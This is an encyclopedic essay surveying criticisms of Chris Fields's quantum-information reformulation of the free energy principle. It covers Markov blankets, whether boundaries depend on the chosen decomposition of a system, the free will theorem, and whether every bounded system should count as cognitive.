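# Criticisms of Chris Fields's free energy and quantum agency framework

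## The free energy principle and Fields's quantum version of it

The free energy principle (FEP) is the claim that any system which stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it minimizes a quantity called variational free energy, and so as if it were inferring what goes on outside it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. *The Free Energy Principle* (Ramstead 2024) recounts how, from the 2010s on, it grew into a general claim about physical things, with applications from immune systems to social networks. In 2022 Chris Fields, with Friston, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin, reformulated the principle in quantum information theory. Their version covers any physical system that is separable from its surroundings, including quantum fields and black holes. It treats each such system as an observer and, assuming the system freely chooses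 how to measure, as an agent.

Fields is a biophysicist with a first degree in physics and a doctorate in philosophy. He has worked with Levin and others at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University since 2014. His main interest is modelling how living systems recognise objects and treat them as persisting individuals, using ideas from quantum information theory and the theory of computation.

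### The classical principle

Friston's version begins by sorting variables into four groups. Internal states describe the inside of a system, and external states describe its environment. Between them lie sensory states, which affect the internal states but are not affected by them, and active states, which affect the external states but are not affected by them. For a bacterium, one might treat the cell's chemistry as internal, the receptors as sensory, the flagella as active and the sugar in the water as external.

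The sensory and active states together make up the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. In this idealised picture, someone who already knew the state of every receptor and flagellum would learn nothing more about the sugar by looking inside the cell. The term comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò explain in *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* (2022) that a node's blanket in such a network consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Critics dispute whether Friston uses the term in the same sense.

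The principle also needs the system to last. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the condition as a non-equilibrium steady state, which means roughly that the odds of finding the system in each of its states hold steady even though energy keeps flowing through it. Some states are then common and others rare. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of a state, so improbable states have high surprisal; a human body at 37 degrees has low surprisal and one at 30 degrees has a great deal. Calculating surprisal directly would generally mean summing over every possible state of the outside world. Variational free energy is the tractable substitute, an upper bound on surprisal. In the classical form that Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, take over from Friston, it reads:

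F(π) = ℑ(π) + D_KL[ Q_μ(η) ‖ P(η | b) ] ≥ ℑ(π)

Here b is the state of the blanket, μ is the internal state, π is the two together, and η is the external state. The first term, ℑ(π) = −log P(π), is the surprisal. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution Q_μ(η) differs from P(η | b). Q_μ(η) is the distribution over external states that the internal state encodes (the system's implicit belief), and P(η | b) is the correct posterior given the blanket. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal.

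A small example, simplified to a single observation, shows the arithmetic. An animal hears a rustle that it had a probability of 0.5 of hearing, so the surprisal is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The rustle came either from the wind or from a predator, and the correct posterior is 0.8 for wind and 0.2 for predator. The animal's brain encodes 0.5 for each. The divergence is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ −0.34 + 0.66 = 0.32 bits,

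and the free energy is about 1.32 bits. If the belief shifts to (0.7, 0.3), free energy drops to about 1.04 bits, and at (0.8, 0.2) it reaches 1 bit and can go no lower, because all that remains is the surprisal. To get below that, the animal has to act so that it meets more probable observations; one with a probability of 0.9 carries only 0.15 bits. Friston and his coauthors call this combination of revising beliefs and acting on the world active inference.

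The words "as if" matter here because the principle doesn't require a rock to calculate anything. Ramstead, who has written with both Friston and Fields, states the principle in terms of how a thing will look to an external observer.

### Cutting an isolated system in two

The 2022 paper starts from a single isolated quantum system, U, with nothing outside it. It requires only one law, unitarity, the axiom that an isolated quantum system evolves without losing information. Fields and colleagues then divide U into two parts, A and B. A choice of how to divide a quantum system into parts is called a decomposition. A might be a cell and B the rest of the universe, but the formalism allows a great many other divisions, and Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò call theirs "arbitrarily-chosen".

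For A to have a state of its own, A and B must be separable. Two quantum systems in a pure joint state are separable if that state is a product of their individual states, and entangled if it is not. The paper measures the difference by the entanglement entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where one writes the joint state as a sum of matched pairs, each a state of A with a state of B, and pᵢ is the weight of the i-th pair. A single pair of weight 1 gives S = 0, which is separability. Two pairs of weight one half give 1 bit, the most that two qubits (quantum systems with two basis states each) can share.

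Interacting systems do not stay exactly separable. The Hamiltonian of U, the operator for its energy, is the sum of three terms, H_U = H_A + H_B + H_AB, where H_AB is the interaction. If H_AB is weak compared with H_A and H_B, and the period of interest is short compared with the time entanglement takes to build up, S stays close to zero and the paper treats A and B as approximately separable. Everything that follows depends on this approximation. It fails in the long run, and the paper's claim about unitarity follows from that failure.

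### The screen

Given separability, the authors write the interaction in a particular form:

H_AB = β k_B T Σ αᵢ Mᵢ, with i running from 1 to N

Each Mᵢ is an operator with only two possible outcomes, +1 and −1, so it is mathematically equivalent to a yes/no question. The weights αᵢ add up to one. The factor in front sets the energy scale. In it, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and β is a number no smaller than ln 2, because by Landauer's principle irreversibly recording one bit requires at least ln 2 × k_B T of energy. The paper describes physical interaction as thermodynamics times yes/no questions. If three equally weighted questions have the answers +1, +1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1/3, and the interaction transfers a third of β k_B T.

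The answers are encoded on a holographic screen, the boundary that carries all the information two separable systems exchange. The name comes from black hole physics, where the holographic principle limits what an outsider can learn about a region to what the region's surface can encode. The same limit applies here, so A cannot detect any change inside B that leaves H_AB unchanged. One can picture the screen as an array of N non-interacting qubits. Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò describe a four-step cycle in which B sets the qubits, A measures them, A sets them, and B measures them. They call the screen ancillary. It is part of neither A nor B, and the states of its qubits do not belong to the state space of U.

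In this framework, the screen serves as the Markov blanket. Setting a qubit corresponds to an active state, and measuring one corresponds to a sensory state. Because the exchange is symmetrical, A's actions are B's sensations and vice versa, so the organism and its environment observe each other in the same sense.

### Quantum reference frames

An observer needs a standard to interpret a bit on the screen. Suppose B sets a qubit to "up" along some axis. A is certain to get "up" when measuring along the same axis, but along a perpendicular axis "up" and "down" are equally likely, and A cannot distinguish this from ordinary noise. The axis is the simplest case of a quantum reference frame (QRF), a physical system used as a standard of measurement. Metre sticks and clocks are familiar examples. The paper treats the decisive QRFs as internal to the observer, on the grounds that a metre stick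 is useless to anything that cannot already compare lengths. It also assumes that A and B choose their axes independently, and its account of agency relies on this "free choice".

Most QRFs act on only some of the qubits, and such a subset is called a sector. The observers of interest here have at least three sectors. An observer reads one sector, E, as its environment and uses another, Y, as memory. It never reads the remainder, F, which supplies energy to the other sectors and removes their waste heat. The total number of bits is fixed, so enlarging one sector shrinks another. A more stable memory needs more energy, which requires a larger F and a smaller E, unless the observer accepts coarser records. To follow an object, the observer has to divide E further into a reference part that stays constant (such as the size and labelling of a laboratory instrument) and a pointer part that varies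 (such as its needle). A bacterium that measures the salt around it doesn't need this further division, because it doesn't assign the concentration to a particular object.

Oggad, Glazebrook and Fields (2026) still use this construction in *What an Observer Reads off a Holographic Screen*, where they compare the qubits to stars and the observer's groupings of them to constellations. In their model the observer perceives only the product of the values in each constellation. A constellation of a hundred stars with one at −1 therefore looks the same as one with forty-nine at −1, since an odd number of −1s gives a product of −1. Two observers who group the same stars differently can perceive different things. The 2022 papers describe the interaction as symmetric under any swap of qubits until the QRF breaks the symmetry. But Oggad and colleagues prove that, once all the questions concern spin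 along one axis, swapping two qubits leaves the interaction unchanged exactly when their weights are equal. Where the weights differ, the interaction would therefore seem to distinguish the qubits before any QRF comes in.

### Prediction error in place of free energy

An observer with a memory can learn. A writes successive records of E into Y, and each write counts as one tick of A's own clock. From the records A builds up a Markov kernel, which is in effect a table giving, for each record, the probabilities of the next. There is also a "true" kernel, which describes how the bits in E really behave as the whole of U evolves. A's prediction error at tick k is the distance between the two:

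Er_E(k) = d( M_E^A(k), M_E(k) )

M_E^A is the kernel that A has learned, and M_E is the true kernel. Suppose a sector has a single bit, and the next record is 1 with probability 0.8 after a 0 and with probability 0.5 after a 1, but A has learned 0.5 for both. The paper does not specify a metric, but if we use the largest gap between corresponding probabilities, A's error is 0.3. Learning can reduce this error. Noise is harder to remove, and some of it is structural. When B's sectors do not align with A's, bits that A is not reading influence the bits it is reading.

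Under the quantum FEP, a system A acts so as to minimize the error Er_X for each QRF X that it can deploy. The errors are treated separately because some QRFs, such as those for position and momentum, do not commute. A cannot deploy these together, and once it switches between them, a single error for the whole of E is no longer well defined.

The quantum version of the free energy principle replaces free energy with prediction error, built from quantities that an observer could record. The paper does give quantum counterparts of surprisal and of the divergence term, using the state of the whole screen and the states of A and B. But it notes that, strictly speaking, neither expression is "well-defined in the current setting", because the construction constrains neither the state of A nor the state of B. A also cannot observe the whole screen, since F stays unread by definition. The replacement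 changes more than notation. Classical free energy was useful because it was an upper bound on surprisal, and without a well-defined surprisal the new quantity has nothing to bound. Only the looser reading of free energy as a prediction error carries over. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023), which Fields and Friston co-wrote, defines it more loosely still, as the difference between the bit string a system last wrote on the screen and the string it then reads back.

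### What the quantum version drops, and what it claims

The quantum version drops two of Friston's assumptions. The first is a background spacetime in which systems can be separated by distance. In the quantum version, the boundary is a division of the state space, and space is one more observable, for which a given system may or may not have a QRF. A therefore cannot keep classical records privately, because its memory is on the screen, where B can disturb it. The second assumption is that randomness is independent of the observer. Friston's equations contain random fluctuations that belong to the world, whereas Fields and colleagues treat all probabilities as relative to an observer and attribute uncertainty to A's ignorance of B's state and dynamics.

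The paper claims three results. First, if one assumes free choice, one can define an agent entirely within a quantum information theory that presupposes neither a spacetime nor a preferred scale. Second, the FEP has a quantum formulation that applies to generic quantum systems. Third, this formulation becomes equivalent to unitarity as prediction error goes to zero.

Critics of this line of work object that its boundaries are features of a model and not of the world, that it stretches "cognition" to cover everything, and that nothing could refute it. They were mostly writing about Friston. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), appeared two years before the quantum version. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined the classical principle in linear systems, according to *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022),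 a reply to their paper. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticized the literature on Markov blankets that had grown up around Friston's work. Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, mind, agency*, complain that nobody has convincingly connected minimizing free energy with evolutionary fitness, and they name Friston's principle as the target. Steven Byrnes's blog post *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* also criticizes the principle as Friston first conceived it.

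*A Tale of Two Principles*, a 2026 article, names Fields and uses his and Levin's idea of reference frames to argue that an organism's own organisation partly defines the states of its Markov blanket. The other objections do not address Fields directly, and some apply to his version better than others. A flaw in Friston's stochastic equations need not affect Fields's construction, which does not use them, but a doubt about who draws the boundary applies to any decomposition of U.

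## Whether Markov blankets are real boundaries

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) give the fullest statement of the doubt about who draws the boundary. They criticize the use of Friston's principle to work out where a mind or an organism ends, and object that the term "Markov blanket" covers two things. A Pearl blanket is a tool of statistical inference, while a Friston blanket is taken to be a physical boundary. Nobody disputes the mathematics of Pearl blankets, but Bruineberg and colleagues think that much of the literature uses it to make Friston blankets seem credible without arguing that it supports them.

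Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A Markov blanket exists only relative to a set of probabilistic dependencies, which modellers usually draw as a network of variables.
2. Which network is right depends on the available data, the level of detail and the purpose of the modeller.
3. So the location of a blanket depends at least partly on modelling choices.
4. Anyone who treats a blanket as an organism's real edge therefore has to show that one network maps onto the world in a privileged way.
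5. The mathematics takes a network (or a set of equations) as its starting point and cannot supply that mapping. A further premise has to supply it, and that premise needs its own defence.

The critics' main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make the patient's spinal neurons fire, and so can a motor command from the patient's brain. If the motor command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child in the network, and the hammer is that child's other parent. A Markov blanket includes the other parents of a state's children, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's interface with the world. Leaving those parents out would exclude the hammer, but the boundary would no longer guarantee conditional independence, which was the reason for using a Markov blanket.

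A finer network would have the same problem, though a defender might say that this one is too coarse because the hammer hits a tendon and not a neuron. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Anderson's observation that there is always some cause closer to the brain than the last one named, down to the ions at the final gate. The data also limit how fine the network can be, since nobody can build a network of single neurons from a brain scan that only measures blocks of tissue.

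### Inference with a model and within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a network to infer something about the world, and Pearl blankets simplify the calculation. In "inference within a model", the network represents both the organism and its surroundings, and one part of it supposedly infers the states of the other, so the blanket has to be the organism's actual boundary.

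Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" belongs to the second programme. Particles move through a fluid under short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces. At the end of the run, Friston tabulates which particles influence which, takes the eight most densely coupled as internal states, and traces their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. On a plot of the soup, the blanket looks like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the table includes electrochemical influences but omits Newtonian ones without explanation. The number of internal states also seems arbitrary. Because the forces act only at short range, it isn't surprising that the blanket particles surround the internal ones.

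Bruineberg and colleagues see three ways to connect a network model with Markov blankets to the world. A literalist holds that the world is itself such a network. The mathematics assumes this metaphysical position but doesn't establish it. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries, and so must explain why one network is privileged. An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world this way. Bruineberg and colleagues have little objection to instrumentalism, but they think it gives up the interesting claims about where minds end.

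In his commentary, published alongside the article, Friston partly accepts this. He says Pearl and Friston blankets are the same thing in static and dynamic settings, and confirms that his principle uses blankets to model the actual boundaries of living systems. But he denies that any blanket is privileged. Many partitions of a system have nontrivial blankets, both within a scale and across scales, and he argues that this doesn't make a particular partition arbitrary.

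That seems right. Once someone has fixed the variables and the equations, whether a given set is a blanket is a matter of fact. But this doesn't explain where the variables came from, and it doesn't help a philosopher who wanted the formalism to pick out one boundary for the mind.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also argues that the two blankets are one object in different mathematical contexts. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number in the naturals and the reals, although only the reals have other numbers between 1 and 2. He then takes the instrumentalist option. He reads the principle as part of physics and as a source of models of boundaries, which scientists can compare by how well they account for the evidence. This position is consistent, but Bruineberg and colleagues had already allowed for it. They objected to drawing metaphysical conclusions from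 the formalism, which an instrumentalist doesn't do.

Lincoln Colling's commentary shows that the problem is older than the free energy principle. A well-known model of coordination fits both a person rotating both wrists and two people swinging their legs side by side. Some researchers concluded that the two people form a single system, because the equations do not break into separate parts. But coupled pendulum clocks behave in the same way, and explaining why they synchronise on the same wall but not on opposite walls requires mentioning the vibrations that pass through the wall. Colling argues that such facts about mechanism justify the choice of boundary, and that a theorist has to find them independently of the formalism.

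### Physical boundaries without blankets

Other objections concern the mathematics. Biehl and colleagues found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's work and proved that neither implies the other. The 2013 paper defines a blanket by influence, with internal and external states acting on each other only through the sensory and active states. Later papers define it by conditional independence in the steady-state probabilities.

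The absence of direct influence between internal and external variables is neither necessary nor sufficient for their conditional independence. If a fair coin is tossed every second, and an internal variable and an external variable each copy the previous toss, neither variable acts on the other. Yet they always agree, and knowing the current toss doesn't remove the correlation, because both reflect the toss before it. If the two variables instead swap values every second, with a small chance of error in each direction, they act on each other directly. But in the long run all four combinations of their values are equally likely, so at any one moment neither variable carries information about the other.

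Biehl and colleagues also disputed the step from Markov blankets to inference. Friston's free energy lemma states that one can rewrite the motion of the internal and active states in terms of free energy, using a belief about the external states that depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that meets both blanket conditions but for which no such belief exists. If the belief may also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma becomes trivially true.

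Even where the lemma holds, it shows only that certain gradients of the divergence between the belief and the correct posterior are zero. The divergence can still be nonzero, so a belief that was always wrong by the same 0.32 bits would meet this condition.

Friston replied in his commentary that this sort of puzzlement generally arises from linear edge cases. But a linear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all systems, and Friston and his coauthors have since added assumptions. Biehl and colleagues showed that under one later combination of assumptions, the sensory states can no longer influence the internal states directly. It is then hard to see why anyone would call them sensory. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the argument can be repaired.

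Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that real systems don't often have Markov blankets. The idea comes from networks without loops or time. Living systems are full of feedback and stay out of equilibrium, which produces correlations between system and environment across the physical boundary. This makes a blanket in the steady-state sense "highly unusual". The copied coin is a simple example, since the boundary's past affects both sides in a way that its present state doesn't reveal.

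### Detecting moving blankets

The best reply is to define the blanket over whole trajectories, as Beck and Ramstead (2025) do in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Given the coin's entire history, the two variables that copy it are fixed and therefore independent. They concede much of Aguilera and Buckley's criticism of the older definition, however, because they accept that systems with the right pattern of influence do not generally have blankets in their steady state.

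It also allows blankets to move, which bears on a complaint in Raja and colleagues' 2021 paper *The Markov blanket trick* that some systems have no blanket at all. The usual example is a flame, whose matter changes constantly, so no fixed set of particles could be its boundary. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. An element cannot pass from object to environment without first becoming boundary. Among the many labellings that satisfy this rule, the algorithm favours those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

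Across 200 simulated flames travelling along a fuse, the most common labelling had the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Some runs instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse as models. So flames can have Markov blankets, and the objection fails in that case.

The result was less tidy for a simulated Newton's cradle with five balls. An older method that looks for static blankets picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm found two solutions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are swinging, the nearly stationary balls are the environment, and the boundary appears only briefly during collisions. In the less common one, the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both match ways people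 see the toy.

Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, so blankets alone cannot pick out things. They therefore had to add parsimony, a principle from outside the free energy principle. They say that a good label helps with prediction and data compression but does not imply that the labelled object has metaphysical significance. This is very close to what Bruineberg and colleagues asked for, because the extra premise is explicit and the boundaries belong to the best model.

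### Fields's answer: separability

These technical results concern Friston's equations and do not transfer directly to Fields's framework. For Fields and colleagues, a boundary exists where two systems are separable, and separability depends on how the observer describes them. Here Fields cites Zanardi's 2001 paper *Virtual Quantum Subsystems*, which points out that entanglement depends on how one chooses to divide a system into subsystems.

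Two qubits are enough for an example. Take the Bell state

|Φ⁺⟩ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2.

If each qubit counts as a subsystem, the state consists of two matched pairs, each with weight one half, so the entanglement entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two qubits. In Fields's terms, there is then no boundary between the qubits.

But the same four-dimensional space has another natural basis, made up of four Bell states:

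|Φ^±⟩ = (|00⟩ ± |11⟩) / √2 and |Ψ^±⟩ = (|01⟩ ± |10⟩) / √2.

One can identify each of these states by whether its two bits match (Φ) or differ (Ψ) and whether its sign is plus or minus. One can then treat these two properties as the states of two new qubits, a "parity" qubit and a "phase" qubit. The original state becomes |match⟩ ⊗ |plus⟩, which is a single pair with weight 1, so the entropy is 0. The state has not changed, but under this division it has two separable parts.

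The change also works in the other direction. If the first original qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second is in 0, the original qubits are separable, but the parity and phase qubits share 1 bit of entanglement.

Zanardi and colleagues argue in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced* that the correct division into subsystems depends on which interactions and measurements are available. For an experimenter who can only handle each original qubit separately, the subsystems are those two qubits, while for one who can only measure parity and phase, they are parity and phase.

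### Whether this concedes the point

Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism of Markov blankets largely applies to Fields's boundaries. They argued that blankets depend on a choice of model, and Fields makes boundaries depend on a choice of decomposition. Marco Facchin's commentary on their article also applies. Facchin argued that one has to pick out a system before one can find its Pearl blanket, so the blanket cannot identify the system. Fields likewise has to divide U into A and B before there is a screen between them.

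Still, Fields could reply, as Friston does, that a choice among boundaries need not be arbitrary. For a given decomposition, the amount of entanglement is a physical fact. But separability at a single moment is easy to arrange. Harshman (2011), in *Observables can be tailored to change the entanglement of any pure state*, showed that for any known pure state in a finite-dimensional space, one can construct observables that divide the space so that the state has any amount of entanglement the dimensions allow. If the space can be divided at all, some division gives zero entanglement.

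Experimenters' limited control and the need for a division to last both narrow the choice. *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018) notes that entanglement is completely relative only when control over the system is absolute, and real experimenters can make only a restricted set of measurements. Harshman's result also concerns one state, whereas Fields's requirement of weak interaction has to hold for as long as anyone wants to describe A and B. A cell and the water around it may satisfy that requirement, but two halves of a cell probably do not, because they interact so strongly. Whether a division satisfies it depends mostly on the laws of motion, which could make some boundaries much better than others. But many divisions may pass this test, and it does not single out the organism.

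Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, reached a similar conclusion from the realist side. He argued that whether blankets are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment at all, and that this distinction needs a metaphysical foundation. Fields offers a physical criterion for it, which is the kind of stated premise Bruineberg and colleagues wanted. But his criterion makes the distinction relative, which realists hoped to avoid.

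The framework also risks a regress. If the available measurements determine the subsystems, an observer must already exist to make them. But in Fields's framework an observer is itself a subsystem with a boundary, so it is unclear what draws the first boundary.

Fields could avoid the regress by saying that nobody chooses the decomposition. All the decompositions exist in the mathematics, and each separable part counts as an observer relative to its own decomposition. This position is coherent and fits his willingness to divide U in any way he likes. But it gives up the advantage of Zanardi's operational reading, in which the available measurements narrow the choice. Boundaries then become extremely common, and we learn little about a system from the fact that it has one.

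### Separability and conditional independence

The framework also requires the screen to function as a Markov blanket. Ramstead and colleagues say it does, because it "assures conditional independence" between the states of the system and those of its environment, but separability and conditional independence are different conditions.

Conditional independence allows two things to be correlated, provided that the blanket accounts for the correlation. A thermostat's internal setting and the temperature of a room can match nine times out of ten and still be independent given the state of the sensor. This matters to Friston because internal states are supposed to carry information about external ones. In a pure product state, A and B are uncorrelated, so the outcomes of measurements on them are independent without conditioning on anything. Separability is therefore stronger than conditional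 independence at that moment, and it doesn't refer to a third set of variables. The screen isn't part of the state space of U, so it cannot play the role that the sensor plays in the thermostat.

Fields can recover the correlation in two ways. Someone who doesn't know which product state U is in can describe U with a mixture, and mixtures of product states can be correlated. Alternatively, the correlation can be on the screen, where A stores its memory. The second option fits the framework better and resembles Beck and Ramstead's definition, in which the whole history of the boundary separates the two sides. But this resemblance is an analogy, and it would take a further argument to show that weak interaction between A and B produces that separation.

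In Aguilera and Buckley's classical systems, feedback through the boundary builds up correlations between inside and outside. Their worry also has a counterpart in Fields's systems, where entanglement eventually ends separability.

### Models, things and solipsism

Fields rejects literalism, claiming that physics itself forbids mistaking a model for the thing modelled. One reason is that the screen between A and B limits what A can detect, so A's model of B can fit everything A will ever observe and still leave open what B is like inside.

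The 2022 paper distinguishes epistemic solipsism, which concerns what an observer can know, from metaphysical solipsism, which concerns what exists. The framework leads only to the epistemic kind, because A has no access to anything beyond its own screen, but B is there from the start as the other part of U.

But the claim that B exists comes from a description of U as a whole, and no one can observe U from outside because nothing is outside it. The physicists who write down U, A and B are themselves bounded observers. If the ban on confusing models with things applies to everyone, it applies to their description too, and the division between A and B is part of their model. Fields can accept this without contradiction, and so could Bruineberg and colleagues, who had found this instrumentalist position unobjectionable.

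## Whether every bounded system is cognitive

Fields's framework counts anything with a boundary as an observer, so if boundaries are this common, observers are too. Critics object that calling a cell, a stone and a storm all "observers" no longer tells us much about any of them. How broadly the framework actually applies the word depends on a definition in the 2022 paper and on what Fields and Levin have since added to it.

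### Agents and trivial agents

Fields and colleagues define an agent as a system whose internal dynamics break the swap symmetry of its boundary, meaning that the system treats some boundary bits differently from others.

Strictly, this defines a nontrivial agent, and the paper calls only nontrivial agents "cognitive". A trivial agent chooses only the basis in which it reads from and writes to its boundary. The paper describes such systems as inert, with no internal capacity to process information. Its purest example is a black hole, where nothing that happens inside affects the information on the horizon, so the radiation that comes out looks like noise.

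The 2022 paper therefore doesn't claim that every bounded system is cognitive. But it calls trivial agents "an unusual special case" and treats agency as something to expect of a physical system. On this view, the "merely physical" needs explaining, which reverses the usual question of how goals and meanings arose in a world of mechanisms.

The paper gives no count of systems to show that trivial agents are unusual. The most likely argument is that randomly chosen internal dynamics would almost never be symmetric. That may be true, but a system with random interactions can treat bits unequally without remembering or learning anything.

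Oggad and colleagues' result about unequal weights also creates a technical difficulty. It implies that many boundaries have no full swap symmetry, so the internal dynamics has none to break. Fields could repair this by defining an agent directly as a system that sorts its bits into sectors. The sorting would still be invisible from outside because, according to the 2022 paper, it is functional and leaves the interaction unchanged. A nontrivial agent can even look trivial if none of its sectors overlaps with one the observer reads.

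### From interaction to agency

In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) argue that everything that persists is cognitive to some extent, perhaps a minimal one, and that no sharp boundary separates living from nonliving things. They call electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive". They consider macromolecules, biochemical pathways and cells significantly cognitive because these correct errors, learn and remember, and they rank octopuses, humans and ecosystems higher still. They leave open whether life is the same thing as cognition or only a part of it.

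Put together from both papers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Separable systems interact by exchanging information.
2. A system that exchanges information with its surroundings observes them.
3. If experimenters choose their measurements freely, the particles they measure respond freely too.
4. An observer that chooses freely is an agent.
5. Agency is a matter of degree.

So every separable system is an agent to some degree. Under the free energy principle, each of these agents behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings, which is why the framework describes it in cognitive terms.

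Within the formalism, interaction can be treated as information exchange, because any weak interaction of the right form amounts to a set of yes/no questions. A stone warming in the sun exchanges many bits in this sense, but each bit is only one of two distinguishable outcomes and needn't be about anything.

Calling this exchange "observation" is also common in quantum theory. In ordinary use, though, an observer does something with what it registers. Fields and colleagues rely on this ordinary sense when they say that the observers they care about keep a memory for at least one cycle, so that they can compare two measurements. Their argument starts with the quantum sense, which applies to everything, but its conclusion about cognition requires something closer to the ordinary sense.

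### What the free will theorem proves

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published their free will theorem in 2006 and a stronger version in 2009. The theorem concerns spin-1 particles. Measuring the squared spin of such a particle along any direction gives 0 or 1, and quantum theory requires two 1s and one 0 along any three perpendicular directions. Suppose two of these particles are far apart but always give the same result when measured along the same direction. One experimenter measures the first particle along three perpendicular directions, and another measures the second along a single direction, too quickly for any signal to pass between them.

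Suppose that past events fix the result of every possible measurement on each particle. The second particle's result along a given direction can't depend on which triple the distant experimenter picked. Since the two particles' results agree, the first particle's result along that direction can't depend on the rest of the triple either. A single table would then assign 0 or 1 to every direction, with two 1s and one 0 in every perpendicular triple. Kochen and Ernst Specker had already proved that no such table exists, so past events do not fix the results. A set of 33 well-chosen directions is enough to rule the table out.

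The proof depends on the experimenters being free to choose their questions, because it relies on questions they could have asked but didn't. If the past also fixed their choices, it would only have to fix answers to the questions they actually asked.

As Fields and Levin put it, the conclusion is that events in a system's past light cone do not completely determine its behaviour. The past light cone is the region from which a signal no faster than light could have reached the system. They say that the 2009 version replaces the original "if–then" with something stronger, but that version still assumes, as part of an axiom, that the experimenters choose freely. The proof also covers only one kind of particle in one kind of experiment, and extending it to all physical systems needs further argument. Fields gives the broad reading, "If anything has free will, everything does," in the interview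 *The Physics of Free Will*.

This freedom may not amount to choice. In standard quantum theory, nothing in a radioactive atom's past determines when it decays, yet hardly anyone would say that the atom chooses when to decay. Fields and Levin anticipate the objection that this is only randomness and answer that randomness already gives a system some autonomy, the minimum needed for a place on the spectrum of agency. They add that evolution or engineering can build higher forms of intelligence from it.

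I̶t̶ is hard to see how they could build it from that.

A chess program compares the possible moves and picks the one with the best prospects, although its code and inputs fix the result. If a Geiger counter's readings determined the moves instead, the moves would not be fixed by anything in their past light cone, but the program would no longer have a reason for any of them. The kind of choice that matters for cognition is selection among options by their consequences, which neither requires indeterminacy nor follows from it.

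The framework is also deterministic for the universe as a whole. U evolves unitarily, so its state at one time fixes its state at every other time. Fields and colleagues accept this, but distinguish this global determinism from the local determinism that the theorem excludes. A system's "free" behaviour is then fixed by the state of the whole universe, though not by the system's own past. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out free will therefore has no reason to count this behaviour as free.

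In the 2022 paper's examples, an electron's internal states, its charge and mass, never change and so "do not implement choices". A rock's internal states do change, as it takes up water or its atoms decay, but generally not in ways that implement choices interesting to us. Yet on Fields's reading of the theorem, both are as free as anything else. According to the paper, organisms differ in that they direct energy to several QRFs and probe their surroundings in different ways, a difference the theorem does not address.

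### Degrees, thresholds and panpsychism

Fields and colleagues replace the division between agents and non-agents with "continua of 'interestingness'", and cite their definition of agency as an illustration. It is an odd illustration, because the definition requires a system to break a symmetry, and a system either does that or doesn't. Only the nontrivial agents vary by degree, in how many QRFs they deploy and how much energy they use to do so.

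A property can also vary continuously without everything having some of it, as wealth does when some people have none. Trivial agents seem to be at zero on the 2022 scale, but "negligibly cognitive" suggests a small positive amount of cognition. That amount needs a justification, and if the free will theorem can't provide one, only the free energy principle is left.

But the free energy principle is badly suited to deciding which systems are cognitive. *On Bayesian mechanics*, which Ramstead and Friston wrote with several colleagues, notes that the principle covers stones as well as people, and says this makes it impossible to reach conclusive statements within the framework about what separates living from non-living systems, or conscious from non-conscious ones. If that is right, the principle's failure to find a sharp line between cognitive and non-cognitive systems is not evidence that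 the line doesn't exist.

The same point bears on the charge of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. In 2022 Fields and colleagues said that their framework supports a panpsychist perspective on agency, sentience and cognition. By 2025 Fields and Levin were more careful. They said that their position is consistent with the panpsychism of philosophers such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff but doesn't require it, because neither the theorem nor the principle is a theory of consciousness. The later position is easier to defend, since the 2022 remark about sentience had little support in a definition of an agent that doesn't mention experience.

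### Self-production

The philosopher Kathryn Nave disputes the link between stability and agency. A pendulum with friction settles back to its lowest point after a push. Positions near that point are therefore common and others rare, so one can describe the pendulum as keeping its surprisal low, as one can a person whose temperature stays near 37 degrees. If the description fits both, it can't be what makes the person an agent. In her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), Nave argues that autonomous systems can't survive by minimizing prediction error alone.

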